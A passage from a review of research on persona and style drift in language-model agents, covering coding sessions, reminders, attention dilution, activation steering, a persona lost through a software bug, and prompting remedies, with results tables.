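| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these gaps have a margin of error of around 0.4, so the small rises and falls mean little. Three of the models had changed by step 25, and Opus 4.1 never did. Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5 already showed a gap at the first checkpoint, and the gap shrank slightly afterwards.

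When a session outgrows the context window, coding agents compact it by replacing older messages with a summary. Over 169 compactions, Sonnet 5's gap changed by an average of −0.03. Ding and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any change within ±0.08 as negligible, which is a generous margin because the average gap on this model was only 0.165. The confidence interval extends to −0.074, which rules out a full return to the default style, but compaction could still remove up to 45% of the average gap.

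The gap depends on which model judges it. Five judges gave Sonnet 5 averages from −0.116 to 0.166, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 5 drifted at all. The differences between the tested models are more reliable, since every judge found more drift in Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

### A short reminder

Ding and colleagues then inserted a reminder of about 78 tokens, containing a statement that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and an example of a one-line answer to a request for a command. On Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. The score was still near the maximum about 100 messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded.

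This is lexical leakage in a new setting. A model that has just read "You don't have aesthetic preferences" will naturally decline to name a favourite language, and declining earns a high score. Repeating the same instruction twice without the demonstration worked at least as well (2.99). Unrelated exchanges of the same form, such as converting units, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any brief, orderly exchange produces part of the effect. The reminder also raised scores in models that hadn't drifted.

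The reminder's effect on behaviour depended less on its personality content, which seems to have added almost nothing on four strict formatting tasks. Sonnet 5 followed the format 82.1% of the time after a real session, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions.

The judged style also predicted behaviour poorly. Opus 4.1 showed no drift on the questions, but when it was asked for a single command, its typical reply was 7 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler. In another test, three models predicted the next tool call of a coding session. They got its arguments right more often after reading the real session than after reading an unrelated one, probably because the real session contained the relevant files and errors. Ding and colleagues didn't test the reminder on tool calls.

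### Weakening attention to the system prompt

An early explanation for drift comes from a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, recount that Li's team found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B, now an old model, talked to each other. The proposed cause was attention decay. A model divides its attention over all the text in its context, and the shares add up to 1. If $S$ is the set of word-pieces in the system prompt and $a_i$ measures how relevant word-piece $i$ looks, the system prompt's share is

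$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} e^{a_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}}$$

where the lower sum runs over the whole context. If every word-piece looks equally relevant, a system prompt of 300 word-pieces gets 30% of the attention in a context of 1,000 and 3% in a context of 10,000. Li's team proposed a remedy called split-softmax, which reserves a minimum share for the system prompt. It requires access to the model's internals.

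Dilution by length can't explain the drift in coding sessions, because the models kept more of their usual style after filler of the same length than after real sessions. Sonnet 4.5 also changed at the first step. Dilution may still explain drift in induced personas, which usually exist only as text in the prompt, whereas the default assistant character comes from training.

### The Assistant Axis and the pull of other text

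In 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues proposed an explanation based on an "Assistant Axis", a direction they identified in a model's activations that separates its default assistant character from other characters. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, models move along this axis during long conversations, particularly when they reflect on themselves or talk with vulnerable users. Most coding sessions involve neither self-reflection nor vulnerable users.

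If movement along the axis causes drift, pushing a model back along it should restore the assistant style. Ding and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen3-32B's activations. Stronger steering moved the activations back toward the assistant end, but the score for assistant style fell by 0.24 points. They tested only four strengths, including zero, at one layer and didn't check whether the steered answers remained fluent, so this is weak evidence that movement along the axis doesn't cause drift. It does show that activations can move toward the assistant end without the model's answers becoming more assistant-like.

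Imitation fits the coding results better. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model tended to settle into a style typical of that model, and two different models moved toward each other's styles by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A model that reads pages of another agent's informal work log may pick up the log's tone within a few steps. This would explain why excerpts from unrelated sessions changed Sonnet 5's style about as much as the right session did.

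### When the persona is no longer in the prompt

Sometimes a persona disappears because the software stops sending it to the model. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated Paul, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's personality in a SOUL.md file. After a series of automatic "heartbeat" messages, which check whether the agent has anything to do, Paul answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else.

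The problem occurred because faulty software added the persona to the system prompt when a session began but not when it resumed. The conversation history remained, so the model could still read what Paul had said. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive messages had made the model gradually lose the persona, but the problem never occurred in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

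| Before the user's message | Persona in system prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | Every turn | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | First turn only | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| A conversation rich in the persona | First turn only | 0 of 20 sessions lost the identity |

The agent failed if it treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise the chat channel or answered with the heartbeat code. One heartbeat was as harmful as fifteen, which is evidence against a gradual decline. Restoring the persona to the system prompt worked in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five where the agent had just referred to Paul as someone else.

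The loss could also go unnoticed. In some sessions, the agent began chatting normally again after the user contradicted it. When Fraile Navarro then asked 18 of these agents "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their system prompt. Checking only tone would miss this loss of identity, and checking only identity would miss the failures in the coding sessions, where the agents changed their tone but still knew who they were.

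The study covers one model and one program, and it measured replies rather than trait-driven choices. Still, before attributing drift to the model, developers can log the full request at each turn to check whether it still includes the persona.

### When to remind a model, and of what

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies for drift in prompted personas. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with high or moderate ADHD telling a friend about the school day. ADHD is a diagnosis rather than a personality trait, but it was induced in the same way. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

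In some conversations the model received reminders at three fixed points, and in others it received one whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting value. The reminder was either the whole persona repeated or a two-sentence instruction to remember it. In another condition, a monitoring model wrote specific instructions to correct symptoms that had become too weak or too strong.

| Remedy | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
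|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | When score moves | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When score moves | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instructions | When score moves | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The drop from 27.5 to 7.6 is the clearest sign in these studies that an induced persona can fade. Some of the drop may come from the natural course of the conversation, since a student who has already described a distracting lecture might move on to something else. A comparison with real students' conversations would show how much decline to expect.

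The timing of reminders made no clear difference overall. Waiting for the score to move before sending one didn't save effort, because those conversations typically received four or five reminders of the fixed types instead of three. Content mattered more. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, and specific instructions worked far better than both.

The 87% figure overstates the benefit of the specific instructions for two reasons. First, it leaves out the early decline, which happened before any remedy could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific instructions and 19.9 without a remedy, which makes the decline 61% smaller. Second, the monitoring model worked from the same 18 ratings that Leins and colleagues used to measure success. If a model is told to show more of a symptom and is then scored on that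 symptom, a better score shows that the model follows instructions, but not that its character has become more stable.

Reminders in this study wore off quickly, while the one for coding agents lasted about 100 messages. One likely reason is that Leins and colleagues deleted each reminder after the next reply, whereas the coding reminder stayed in the context. The coding reminder also specified behaviour close to the models' defaults, which is presumably easier to maintain than an unusual character.

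*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) changes the conversation history instead of adding reminders. When two agents talk, each may lose track of who said what and start to echo the other. The method relabels the history before every turn so that each agent sees its own messages marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. Luo and Laban asked questions about the persona before and during a conversation, and the answers changed less with relabelling in all three models tested. Human checks found no echoing.

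### Few remedies tested on decisions

| Remedy | Study | When it applies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example or reasoning | Wang and colleagues | Every day | Trading decisions |
| Fine-tuning | Wang and colleagues | Before the task | Trading decisions |
| Identity and format reminder | Ding and colleagues | Once | Style of answers, output format |
| Persona in system prompt | Fraile Navarro | Every turn | Replies and stated identity |
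| Reminders and specific instructions | Leins and colleagues | Fixed points or when ratings move | Symptoms shown in conversation |
| Relabelled history | Luo and Laban | Every turn | Answers about the persona, echoing |

Only the trading study tested remedies on decisions. Several of the other remedies are meant to keep the persona in view. The models in the trading study already read their full persona before every choice, but some agents still repeated one action or varied widely between runs. So keeping a persona in view may be necessary for a stable trait, but it doesn't ensure that the agent applies the trait sensibly.

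Researchers could test persistence directly by running the trading task as a single conversation that states the persona only at the start. Comparing the first 20 days with the last 20 would measure how much the persona's effect fades. Repeating the persona halfway through some of the runs would show whether a reminder restores its effect on decisions as well as on tone. The persona should describe the trader without saying when to buy or sell.
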